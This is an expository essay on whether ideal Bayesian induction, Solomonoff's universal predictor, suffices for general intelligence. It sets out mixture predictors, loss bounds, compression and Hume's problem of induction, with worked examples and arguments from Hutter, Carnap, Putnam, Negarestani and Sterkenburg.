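# Is ideal Bayesian induction enough for general intelligence?

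## What the claim says and who makes it

The sufficiency claim is that ideal Bayesian induction is all that general intelligence requires. Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, where true premises do not guarantee a true conclusion. In the Bayesian form of induction, a predictor starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each, which together make up its prior. As data arrive, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made those data likely. Its forecast is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. In the version discussed here, the prior favours simpler hypotheses.

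Suppose a device has printed 0, 0, 0, 0 and the predictor has to forecast the next symbol. Those four symbols have probability 1 under the hypothesis "always 0" and probability 1/16 under the hypothesis "each symbol is the toss of a fair coin", so the data favour "always 0" over the coin. But "four 0s, then 1s for ever" fits the data exactly as well as "always 0". The predictor forecasts a fifth 0 because its prior puts more weight on the shorter rule.

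Defenders of the claim connect sequence prediction to general intelligence by arguing that almost any problem amounts to continuing a sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) treats concept learning, classification and curve fitting as sequence prediction. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who has developed this view furthest, gives two examples of what predicting a hard sequence can require in his answers to questions about the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. The first is a run of a thousand digits beginning 14159, where a person can only guess the next digit unless they recognise the decimals of π and calculate it. The second is a Wikipedia passage about markup languages with twelve words missing. Simple pattern matching fills some of the gaps, but others require English grammar, an idea of counting, or expert knowledge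 of the subject. Hutter concludes that a program that restored missing text as well as a person does would deserve credit for the same understanding. His critics mostly accept the examples but reject this conclusion.

### Three kinds of inference, and the word "ideal"

Philosophers usually distinguish induction from two other kinds of inference. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If every number 5 bus stops at the station and this is a number 5 bus, then it stops at the station. In induction, the conclusion goes beyond the premises. For example, the number 5 has been late forty mornings in a row, so it will be late tomorrow. In abduction, a term from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, we reason from a fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. If the bus is late and there is snow on the hill, perhaps the snow has held it up.

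Writers draw the line between induction and abduction in different places, which affects what "induction alone" leaves out. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap counted every inference whose conclusion goes beyond its premises as inductive. His example was a physicist who states a new law on the basis of experiments, which many writers would call abduction. On Carnap's broad usage, a Bayesian predictor already does some abduction, since it weighs rival explanations against each other. But it weighs only explanations already among its hypotheses, and whether it can come up with new ones is a separate question.

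Rathmanner and Hutter present induction and deduction as separate, parallel systems. Bayes' rule does for induction what the basic rule of logic (from "if A then B" and "A", infer "B") does for deduction, and the prior takes the place of the axioms. Comparing two complete systems in this way doesn't show that one contains the other.

An "ideal" predictor has no limits on time, memory or arithmetic. It can keep all its past data, consider every hypothesis it has, however many there are, and calculate each probability exactly. It gets no extra data and cannot see the future. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it with perfect chess, which a player could achieve by searching every line of play to the end of the game. No computer will ever complete that search, but it defines what chess programs approximate. The comparison is slightly too generous to the predictor, because the chess search would finish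 given enough time, whereas no program can calculate the exact probabilities of the predictor they favour in any finite time. They acknowledge that this is its most significant drawback, but reply that in practice an engineer has to approximate in both cases.

### What counts as general intelligence

Whether the sufficiency claim is true depends partly on what one means by general intelligence, and the main definitions pull in different directions.

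Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A pure predictor has no goals and takes no actions, so it doesn't count as intelligent under this definition until someone adds a goal and a rule for choosing actions. Hutter makes this addition explicitly, though it may look small because a system that knew the consequences of every action would only have to pick the best one.

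In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. The ideal predictor may do poorly by this standard because its guarantees concern total error over a long run of data. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that it may do worse than other methods on short sequences, such as a puzzle in which the solver sees three examples and must produce the fourth. They propose giving the predictor common knowledge beforehand, but on Chollet's measure a skill built on that knowledge shows less intelligence than the same skill acquired from little.

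The philosopher Reza Negarestani sets the most demanding of these standards in "Three Nightmares of the Inductive Mind", an essay in the journal Glass Bead. He holds that general intelligence needs inductive, deductive and abductive methods together, along with a grasp of concepts. Compression, which means finding short descriptions of data, has a place in his account, but he counts only its selective use as intelligent. Knowing when a simplification suits the context requires understanding what the data are about. By this standard, a system that does only induction fails, unless the other abilities turn out to be by-products of very good induction.

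Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, lists creativity, deduction, analogy, language and planning among the aspects of intelligence, and treats them as emerging once a system predicts and chooses well. So the two men agree on much of the list of abilities but disagree about where the abilities come from. Defining intelligence differently won't settle that disagreement, because the definition doesn't affect whether a system that reliably forecasts the next line of a mathematician's proof can also find proofs of its own.

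### Justification, construction and competence

The debate mixes three questions. The justification question is whether there is any justification for expecting the future to resemble past data. The construction question is whether a predictor that learns every pattern can exist, or can at least guide the design of real machines. The competence question is whether perfect prediction would by itself give a system every ability that general intelligence involves. The sufficiency claim answers the competence question, but many of the best-known arguments against it concern the other two.

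Answering "no" to one of these questions does not settle the others. If the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume was right that no argument can justify expecting the future to resemble the past, then a physicist's forecasts are as unjustified as a machine's, yet nobody infers that the physicist lacks intelligence. If no machine can learn every pattern, a machine might still match people, who as far as anyone knows cannot learn every pattern either. A perfect predictor, if one existed, might also still be generally intelligent. And if perfect prediction is not enough for competence, because a flawless forecaster might want nothing and do nothing, its forecasts could still be justified and engineers could still use it as a standard.

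Negarestani does not separate the question of justification from the question of competence. He writes that Hume's problem, in its general form, refutes a purely inductive model of general intelligence. That inference alone fails, for the reason just given about the physicist. But he also holds that every model of general intelligence contains a model of rationality, and this premise can repair the argument. If being intelligent includes having reasons for what one expects, and a purely inductive machine cannot have such reasons, then the question of justification does bear on competence. The repaired argument requires that people have some source of reasons besides induction. Negarestani thinks they do, but someone who doubts this has no reason to accept the argument.

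### From Carnap to Yudkowsky

Negarestani draws a line of descent from Carnap through the mathematician Ray Solomonoff to Hutter and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their claims are mostly more limited than the sufficiency claim, in different ways.

Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945) separates two meanings of "probability". One is how often things happen. The other is the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, which Carnap treated as a logical relation between two sentences. Inductive logic was to be the theory of that relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* classes the approach as "objective Bayesian" because Carnap cared about the initial probabilities, before any learning, on which evidence ought to have an objective effect. He presented the project modestly, as exact rules for what people had always done by common sense.

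In a 1963 radio address, the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a critic of Carnap's inductive logic, proposed to think of a system of inductive logic as a design for a learning machine that extrapolates regularities from the data it receives. If there were a single correct degree of confirmation, a machine that predicted by it would be the cleverest possible learner. A computer with all the observations would then predict as well as the best possible scientist equipped with the best possible theories, and would need no theories itself. Putnam found this incredible and offered a proof that no such machine can exist. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, points out that Putnam expressly did not accuse Carnap of believing in such a rule, but took it to be a hidden consequence of Carnap's assumptions. Carnap himself was wary of the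 idea of an inductive machine. In *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* (1966), he agreed that no machine could invent new theories. He claimed only that one could often calculate how well given evidence supports a given hypothesis, which is much less than a theory of mind.

Solomonoff set out to build what Putnam thought impossible. His 1964 paper, as Sterkenburg quotes it, deals with "the extrapolation of a long sequence of symbols", and Solomonoff suggested that every problem of inductive inference takes this form. He wanted a method at least as good as any other anyone might propose, which would predict directly from past data without first stating scientific laws. These are very large claims about induction, but they do not include the claim that induction is the whole of intelligence.

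That further step came with the idea of compression. A good forecaster can store data in little space, because the standard coding method uses one bit for a symbol forecast with probability 1/2, two bits for one forecast with probability 1/4, and so on. Shorter files therefore mean better predictions. Mahoney (1999) proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence, partly on the ground that people draw on everything they know when they guess the next letter, and set the pass mark at 1.3 bits per character. Programs have since compressed the Hutter Prize's test file, a billion bytes of Wikipedia, to about 116 million bytes, or a little over 0.9 bits per character. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Mahoney's assumes plain letters and spaces, while about a quarter of the Wikipedia file consists of tables, links and markup. Even so, these programs are special-purpose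 compressors limited to a single processor core, and it would be odd to call them generally intelligent. Hutter puts human performance on the same file at perhaps 75 million bytes, so a defender can still say that the pass mark was too lenient. These results suggest that one can infer little about a system's other abilities from its compression score unless the score is very good.

Negarestani attributes to Hutter an "equation of compression with general intelligence", but Hutter has made more careful statements. The Hutter Prize announcement, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, justifies the contest only by saying that compressing well is "closely related to acting intelligently". In his answers about the contest, Hutter names two key concepts, compression and utility maximisation, which means choosing whatever action best serves a goal. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that one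 may argue that optimal intelligence is nothing more than optimal induction combined with optimal decision making. AIXI, the agent Hutter designed on this plan, has both parts. In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2010) calls AIXI a conceptual solution to the problem of AI, though one that no computer can run, and admits that the proofs of its optimality do not yet remove all doubt.

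But the critic has some basis in Hutter's own writing for equating compression with intelligence. While defending the contest's rules, Hutter writes that lossless compression "implies AI", and that most people would agree that a compressor that beat humans on human text was artificial general intelligence. These remarks come closer to the sufficiency claim than anything in his technical papers. The charitable reading is that he thinks induction is the hard part of intelligence and choosing actions is the easy part.

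The evidence for including Yudkowsky in the list is the weakest. Negarestani names him once, for a "Bayesian program of rational AGI", and does not quote him. In his essays on rationality, Yudkowsky treats probability theory as the standard for belief and decision theory as the standard for action, so his view also has two ingredients.

No one in this line of work consistently defends the extreme form of the view, that induction alone is enough for general intelligence. The version worth testing is that ideal induction supplies everything general intelligence needs except a goal and a rule for choosing actions.

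The opponents also disagree among themselves. Putnam's proof concerns construction. Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, extends it to Solomonoff's predictor and concludes that this too fails as a universal learning machine, but he defends Bayesian methods against Putnam's suggestion that some other kind of method avoids the problem. Negarestani attacks the claim on all three fronts, in the essay and later in his book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). He does not object to artificial general intelligence as such, and he thinks a purely deductive model of the mind fails as well. The followers of Karl Popper, including the physicist David Deutsch, deny that knowledge has ever grown by induction, in people or in anything else. They think it grows through guesses and the criticism of guesses.

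## How an ideal Bayesian predictor works

The ideal Bayesian predictor has an exact mathematical definition. It receives a sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and before each symbol arrives it gives a probability that the symbol will be a 1. Two symbols are enough because text, pictures and instrument readings can all be written in binary.

### Hypotheses, weights and forecasts

A hypothesis is a probability measure, which assigns a probability to every finite sequence of 0s and 1s. The empty sequence must have probability 1, and the probability of any sequence must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two continuations, one with a 0 added and one with a 1. A fair coin is the measure that gives every sequence of n symbols the probability 2⁻ⁿ. The rule "always 1" is the measure that gives probability 1 to any run of 1s and probability 0 to any sequence that contains a 0. Because strict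 rules and random processes are both measures, a single predictor can weigh them against each other.

Take a predictor with three hypotheses: "always 1", with a prior weight of 1/4; "alternate, starting with 1", also with 1/4; and a fair coin, with 1/2. These three make up its hypothesis class. The predictor's own probability for a sequence x is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it, which theorists call the mixture:

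m(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x)

Here each μ is a hypothesis and each w is its prior weight. A larger class adds more terms. Suppose the data are 1, 1, 1. "Always 1" gives them probability 1, "alternate" gives them 0, and the coin gives them 1/8. So m(1, 1, 1) = 1/4 + 0 + 1/16 = 5/16.

The predictor then conditions on the data, replacing each hypothesis's prior weight with its term in the sum divided by the whole sum. "Always 1" gets (1/4) / (5/16) = 0.8, the coin gets (1/16) / (5/16) = 0.2, and "alternate" gets 0. To forecast another 1, the predictor averages the hypotheses' forecasts using these weights, which gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9.

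| Data so far | "Always 1" | "Alternate" | Fair coin | Forecast for a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The forecast drops to 0.5 after the first symbol because "always 1" and "alternate" now have equal weight and predict opposite next symbols. The second 1 reduces the weight of "alternate" to 0, where it stays because conditioning only multiplies weights.

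One can also get the same forecast, 0.9, without using the hypotheses, by dividing m(1, 1, 1, 1), which is 9/32, by m(1, 1, 1). The mixture determines every forecast the predictor will make, and the predictor never has to decide which hypothesis is true.

### The loss bound

Theorists usually score forecasts by logarithmic loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the symbol that appeared. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit whichever symbol appears. A forecast of 0.9 for the right symbol has a loss of about 0.15 bits, and a forecast of 0 for the right symbol has an infinite loss. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the losses add, and the mixture's total loss on x is −log₂ m(x).

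The main result about the mixture is that its total loss never exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by more than minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a proof that takes only a few lines. Pick any hypothesis μ with weight w. The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of them is w·μ(x). Therefore

m(x) ≥ w·μ(x)

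and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ m(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) − log₂ w.

The left side is the mixture's loss and −log₂ μ(x) is the hypothesis's loss, so the difference between them is at most −log₂ w.

In the example, "always 1" has lost nothing after 1, 1, 1. The mixture has lost 0.42 bits on the first symbol, 1 on the second and 0.26 on the third. The total is about 1.68 bits, below the bound of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. If the 1s continued forever, the mixture's total loss would approach 2 bits but never reach it. If the data had been 1, 1, 0 instead, both strict rules would have failed. The mixture would have lost 4 bits and the coin 3, and the difference equals the coin's bound of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit.

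The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds for every sequence, including one that an opponent picks to make the predictor forecast badly. But it only compares the mixture with hypotheses in the class, and if all of those forecast badly, the mixture may too.

### When the forecasts become correct

Guaranteeing that the forecasts approach the true probabilities also requires assuming that the process producing the data is in the class and has a weight above zero. The class may be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under these conditions, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true process's probabilities with probability one. Sterkenburg derives this from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

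The loss bound shows roughly why this is true. Averaged over the sequences that the true process might produce, the mixture's total extra loss over all time is at most −log₂ w. No forecaster can expect to beat the true probabilities on any symbol, so the expected extra loss at each step is zero or positive. Infinitely many such losses can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero.

Rathmanner and Hutter give the version for processes that involve no chance. If we sum the probability that the mixture gives to the wrong symbol at each future step, the total is at most the natural logarithm of 1/w. If the device in the example prints only 1s, the total is about 1.13, below the limit of 1.39.

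The phrase "with probability one" allows for exceptions. A fair coin could land on 1 forever, and the mixture would then become nearly certain of the next 1 while the true probability stayed at 0.5. This is consistent with the theorem because such a run has probability zero. Shorter misleading runs are common, though. A fair coin starts with 1, 1, 1 one time in eight, and the predictor then gives the next 1 a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Its forecast stays too high until the first 0.

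The assumption that the truth is in the class matters much more. Suppose the device prints a 1 three-quarters of the time, at random. Eventually the data rule out both strict rules, leaving only the fair coin, and the mixture forecasts 0.5 from then on. A person watching would soon notice that 1s were three times as common as 0s. The predictor has no hypothesis under which 1s are that common, so it keeps losing about 0.19 bits per symbol more than it would by forecasting 0.75. The loss bound still holds, because the mixture does about as well as its best hypothesis.

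One could add a hypothesis for a coin with that bias, but the weights must sum to one, so each addition takes weight from other hypotheses and loosens their bounds. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore advise choosing the smallest class that contains the truth. There are uncountably many possible biases between 0 and 1, so nearly all of them must individually have zero weight. To cover them all, one usually spreads the weight smoothly over the whole range. The total error then has no fixed limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of symbols.

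An ideal Bayesian predictor can also forecast correctly without identifying the correct theory. If two hypotheses in its class give the same probability to every sequence, no data will ever shift weight from one to the other, so the mixture may predict perfectly while its weight stays split between two descriptions of the world. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as harmless because they think decisions depend only on predictions.

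### Every computable hypothesis at once

Someone who knows nothing about the source of the data has no basis for choosing a small class of measures. The universal approach instead includes every computable measure, meaning every measure whose probabilities some program can calculate to any desired precision. There are infinitely many of these, but each has a program, and programs are finite strings of symbols, which can be listed in order. The measures can therefore have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are all positive and sum to one.

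This class contains the fair coin, the coin with a bias of 3/4, the binary digits of π, and any weather simulation that takes random numbers as input. By the convergence theorem, the forecasts of a mixture over this class converge to the correct probabilities whenever a computable process produces the data, so the mixture is a universal predictor. However, Putnam's proof implies that no program can calculate these forecasts.

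The guarantee depends on the assumption that the source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this assumption very weak, since a computer with access to random numbers could simulate every physical system they know of. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about the world, and a hard one to assess. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's joking remark that, as far as Schervish knows, nature does not have to compute things as statisticians do.

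Sterkenburg then considers avoiding the assumption by treating the measures as rival forecasters instead of theories about the world. The loss bound then guarantees that the mixture does nearly as well as any computable forecasting method on any sequence, even one from an uncomputable source. This guarantee is weaker, since the methods might all fail, but it needs no premise about nature. The difficulty is that the mixture isn't computable, so it isn't one of the methods it matches.

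### The Solomonoff prior

Any positive weights are enough for convergence. But a poorly ordered list might put "always 1" in the ten-billionth place, giving it so little weight that its bound would be practically useless. Ray Solomonoff proposed setting the weights according to program length.

Take a universal machine, a computer that can run any program written for any other. This one reads its program bit by bit and prints its output symbol by symbol, without ever erasing anything. Now toss a fair coin for each bit of the program. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so

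M(x) = the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all programs whose output begins with x,

where L is the length of each program. To avoid counting the same program twice, the sum includes only programs that would no longer print x if one cut off their last bit.

Shorter programs get more weight, and a sequence gets more weight when many different programs print it. Suppose that on some machine a 10-bit program prints 1s forever, while the shortest program that prints a million 1s followed by endless 0s takes 25 bits. After a million 1s, both programs fit the data, but the shorter one still has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight. The lengths depend on which universal machine one picks, so that choice affects the answer to Goodman's question of which patterns to extend.

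Rathmanner and Hutter start by treating all programs alike and reach the same weights. For example, if every 5-bit string is equally probable and the machine needs only the first 3 bits to print x, it ignores the other 2, so four of the 32 strings are the same program with different padding. Together these four have probability 4/32, or 2⁻³. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a justification for preferring simple hypotheses, because the preference emerges without being assumed. Sterkenburg is sceptical, because one can build the same family of priors from biased coin tosses, and the weights then no longer halve with each extra bit.

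The Solomonoff prior M, though defined using only programs and coin tosses, equals, up to a constant factor, a mixture like the one in the previous sections, taken over a class that contains every computable measure. Because some programs stop printing, the class has to be slightly wider than the computable measures, and M itself does not satisfy all the rules for a probability measure. The mathematician Leonid Levin made this equivalence rigorous around 1970. The loss bound therefore applies to M, with weights that depend on the length of each hypothesis's shortest program.

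### Complexity and compression

A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. For a thousand digits drawn at random, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves. Changing the universal machine changes every string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other, but the change can still be large for a particular string. No program can calculate the complexity of every string.

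Most strings are incompressible because there are too few short programs to describe them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than 10 bits. No predictor can do much better than chance on the rest. The guarantees are therefore useful only for data with structure that a short program can capture.

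Good forecasts make small files possible because probabilities can be converted into code lengths. Suppose each possible message gets a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another, so the reader always knows where a message ends. Such a code with given lengths exists exactly when the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all the messages is at most one, where l is the length of each message's string. This is Kraft's inequality, and it lets us treat code lengths as probabilities and probabilities as code lengths. An outcome with probability p gets a string of −log₂ p bits, rounded up if necessary.

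Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses a race between eight horses to show how giving likelier outcomes shorter codes reduces the average code length. The horses' chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. Identifying the winner by a fixed-length number would take 3 bits per race. If the codes for the first four horses are instead 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits long, and those for the last four are 6 bits each, the average falls to 2 bits.

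A forecaster's total logarithmic loss, in bits, is therefore the size of the compressed file that one could make with its forecasts. Rounding up to a whole number of bits adds less than one bit in total if one codes the whole sequence as a single message. Conversely, any compression method gives a predictor.

This also explains the loss bound. The weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the example correspond to the code strings 0 for the coin, 10 for "always 1" and 11 for "alternate". To send a long run of 1s to someone who knows how many symbols to expect, one need only send the string 10, because "always 1" determines every symbol. That message is 2 bits long, which is exactly the limit in the bound. In general, it takes −log₂ w bits to name a hypothesis with weight w, and the mixture's total loss is never more than the number of bits needed to name the best hypothesis and then code the data with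 it. The loss is often smaller, because other hypotheses also contribute to the sum.

With the Solomonoff prior, the strings that name hypotheses are programs. If these programs print a finite string and then stop, using the prior is nearly equivalent to finding the shortest program for the data. Bédard proves that the combined weight of all programs for a string is at most a constant times the weight of the shortest one. The match is less exact for sequences that keep growing, but according to *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the gap stays bounded for almost all infinite sequences.

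### How strong the guarantees are

Solomonoff proved the original error bound for this predictor fourteen years after his first paper, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predictor's probability and the true one. The expected total error over all future steps is at most about 0.69 × K, plus a constant, where K is the complexity of the true process. Recent work such as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) still uses this total as its main measure of success.

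When the sequence is deterministic, the loss bound also limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol to which it assigns the higher probability. When it guesses wrong, it has given the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit. If a program of L bits generates the sequence, the total loss can't exceed L bits, so the predictor can make at most L wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 mistakes per bit.

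These limits are finite but large for a complicated source. If the shortest program for the source has a million bits, the bound allows the predictor to lose a million bits more than the source itself would. A forecaster that assigns probability 0.5 to every symbol loses one bit per symbol, so it also stays within that limit for the first million symbols. If we compare the predictor only with the true source, the bound therefore guarantees nothing better than this constant forecast until the data are longer than the source's shortest program.

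In practice the predictor should do better than that early on, because the loss bound holds against every hypothesis at once. For example, the predictor must do about as well as a short, crude program that captures only the letter frequencies of English almost from the start, and then about as well as each better program as the data accumulate. How quickly this helps depends on whether the source has good short approximations, which no theorem establishes.

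The bounds also don't determine when the errors will occur. A device might print 1s for a million steps and then switch, and the predictor would be badly wrong at the switch even if it had done well until then. It does allow for a switch to some extent. After n 1s in a row, it gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. One million is a simple number and 982,093 is not, so the predictor gives a 0 a higher probability after exactly a million 1s than after 982,093, because a rule that changes at a round number has a shorter program. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this strange-looking behavior as reasonable and point out that the sum of these probabilities over all n is finite.

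Sterkenburg argues that the convergence proofs do not support crediting the predictor's success to its preference for simplicity, since they use only the inequality m(x) ≥ w·μ(x), which holds for any positive weights. If we swapped the weights of the thousand shortest programs with those of a thousand much longer ones, the predictor would still converge on every computable source, but it would start with worse bounds for the simple sources and better ones for the favoured complicated ones. No prior can favour complexity indefinitely, because there are infinitely many long programs and their weights must sum to at most one, so all but finitely many must have very little weight. But a prior can still rank any finite set of hypotheses in any order, and the theorems do not show that the world will suit one order better than another.

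## Hume's objection that no prediction from the past can be justified

The guarantees for the ideal predictor are theorems, but none of them implies that the next symbol will fit the pattern so far. David Hume argued that nothing could establish that it will. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he asked what takes us from observed cases to unobserved ones. *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), part of his first *Enquiry*, gives a shorter version, with bread as the main example. All the bread a person has eaten has nourished them, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume asked what reasoning leads from that experience to that expectation.

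### The argument step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* breaks the argument into numbered premises. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. The inference about the loaf relies on a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call it the uniformity principle.
2. There are only two kinds of argument. Demonstrative arguments work by thought alone, as in geometry, and probable arguments rely on experience.
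3. A demonstrative argument can prove only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. One can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction.
5. Every probable argument for the uniformity principle already assumes it.
6. An argument may not assume its own conclusion.

Premises 3 and 4 rule out a demonstrative argument for the principle, and premises 5 and 6 rule out a probable one. By premise 2, there is no other kind of argument.

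To support premise 4, Hume asks the reader to imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire. The idea contains no contradiction. Premise 5 addresses the reply that expecting the future to resemble the past has always worked. That is a fact about the past, so using it to support the next prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past.

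Hume also considered the reply that bread nourishes because of something in its nature. Even if past loaves had a power to nourish, experience shows at most that those loaves had it at that time. To infer that the next loaf has it, one must assume that things that look alike have like powers, and the same question then arises about that assumption, without end. More recently, philosophers including David Armstrong and John Foster have argued that a long regularity would be very hard to explain without a law of nature, so we may infer the law as the best explanation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a law that held only in the part of space and time observed so far might explain the same observations equally well. Foster replied that a law with such limits would be more mysterious than one without them. Perhaps it would, but it is hard to see why our finding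 a law mysterious should affect whether it holds.

The usual reconstruction also needs the premise that an inference is unjustified if no reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion. Scholars disagree about whether Hume held this. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as a kind of psychologist who showed that the expectation comes from habit and not from the faculty of reason. Most readers have taken him to be a sceptic.

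### Why "probably" does not help

People who predict from experience rarely claim to be certain, so they may say only that the next loaf will probably nourish them. Hume's premises leave some room for this reply. If we can imagine that the next loaf is poisonous, we can't prove that it will nourish us, but we may still be able to prove that it very likely will.

Negarestani's Glass Bead essay states the problem in a more general form that is supposed to close the gap. Knowledge of the future would require an inference that guarantees its conclusion and also adds something to its premises. No inference does both, because a valid deduction adds nothing to what its premises contain, and an inference that does add something can't guarantee its conclusion. If we settle for probability instead, and "probable" means "what has happened most often", we have to ask why past frequencies should continue.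 If it means something else, we have to ask why anyone should expect the more probable outcome to happen.

He applies the same reasoning to Carnap's degree of confirmation. For Carnap, a statement such as "this evidence supports that hypothesis to degree 0.9" is a truth of logic. A truth of logic contains no information about the future, so adding one to a record of the past doesn't supply any. If the statement does contain such information, logic alone can't prove it.

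Negarestani also quotes a conversation that the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller imagined between Hume and Carnap. Carnap claims that a procedure is rational if it has a higher probability of success in the long run. Hume asks why anyone should be rational in that sense. Carnap can't answer that it is rational to be rational, because that answer relies on the definition Hume is questioning. Hume adds that there are infinitely many ways to define confirmation, and so infinitely many ways to define rationality.

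Carnap's own work provides an example of this last point. He described a family of inductive methods that differ only in a positive number k. If a ball can be white or black, and w of the first n balls were white, the probability that the next is white is

(w + k) / (n + 2k).

After 40 white balls in a row, the method with k = 1 gives another white ball a probability of 0.98, while the method with k = 1,000 gives it 0.51. Both obey the laws of probability. Choosing between them requires a view about how quickly to learn from the draws, and that view can't be derived from logic.

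Negarestani concludes that there can be no inductive knowledge of the future, and that claiming any is not reasonable in any sense. His argument shows only that nobody can prove, from premises everyone must accept, that a method of prediction will work. His conclusion also requires the premise that a belief is unreasonable without such a proof, and Hume's readers disagree about that premise.

### Where the Bayesian predictor makes its assumption

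In a Bayesian predictor, any assumption about how the future relates to the past must be in the prior, which includes the choice of hypotheses. Given the prior and some data, the forecast follows by arithmetic. Conditioning on the data is therefore a kind of deduction and adds no assumptions about the world.

Suppose three predictors watch someone draw 40 balls from an urn, all of them white.

| What the prior assumes | Forecast for white at the start | Forecast after 40 white balls |
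|---|---|---|
| Every proportion of white balls is equally likely, and each ball goes back in | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Every sequence of colours is equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The urn held 50 white and 50 black balls, and drawn balls stay out | 0.50 | 0.17 |

All three start with the same forecast, see the same balls and condition correctly, but one comes to expect more white balls, another learns nothing and the third comes to expect black ones.

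Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace used the prior in the top row. Laplace defended it by the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to hypotheses when there is no reason to favour any of them. But the prior in the middle row satisfies this principle just as well, by giving equal probabilities to sequences instead of proportions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, philosophers have largely given up looking for an argument from pure reason that would pick out one prior.

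Some have tried to express the uniformity principle as a condition on the prior. The best-known candidate is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations doesn't affect their probability. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless sequence of draws as exchangeable will forecast as if the draws came from an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls. Exchangeability resembles Hume's principle in treating past and future draws alike, but it doesn't guarantee learning from the past. All three priors in the table satisfy it for the draws they cover. The prior in the bottom row can't be extended to an endless sequence because its urn runs out of balls, but the one in the middle row can, and someone who uses it still learns nothing from the draws.

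The Bayesian account does answer one of Hume's questions. Hume noticed that people rely much more on a hundred similar cases than on one, but he could not imagine any reasoning that would draw a different conclusion from a hundred identical cases than from one. Laplace's calculation does this, since the probability that the next ball is white is 2/3 after one white ball and 0.99 after a hundred. The calculation explains how repetition can matter to someone who has the right prior, but not why anyone should have that prior.

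### Justification relative to a prior

Many Bayesians are content with this. Sterkenburg calls the view that inductive inference has only a conditional justification the Bayesian establishment view, and he names the philosophers Simon Huttegger and Colin Howson among its sources. On this view, rationality requires coherent probabilities and conditioning but doesn't determine the prior. Howson compared induction with deduction, where we don't fault logic for failing to prove the premises of a valid argument. In the same way, he wrote, one must put judgements about the world into an inductive argument to get judgements about the world out.

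Frank Ramsey, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, had already seen a difficulty with this in the 1920s. Conditioning produces justified beliefs only if the beliefs one starts with are justified, and Ramsey thought it meaningless to ask whether they are. Chloé de Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, thinks Howson's view can survive this objection. Following Peirce, she suggests on Howson's behalf that people start an inquiry with the beliefs they happen to have, and that only changes to those beliefs need justifying.

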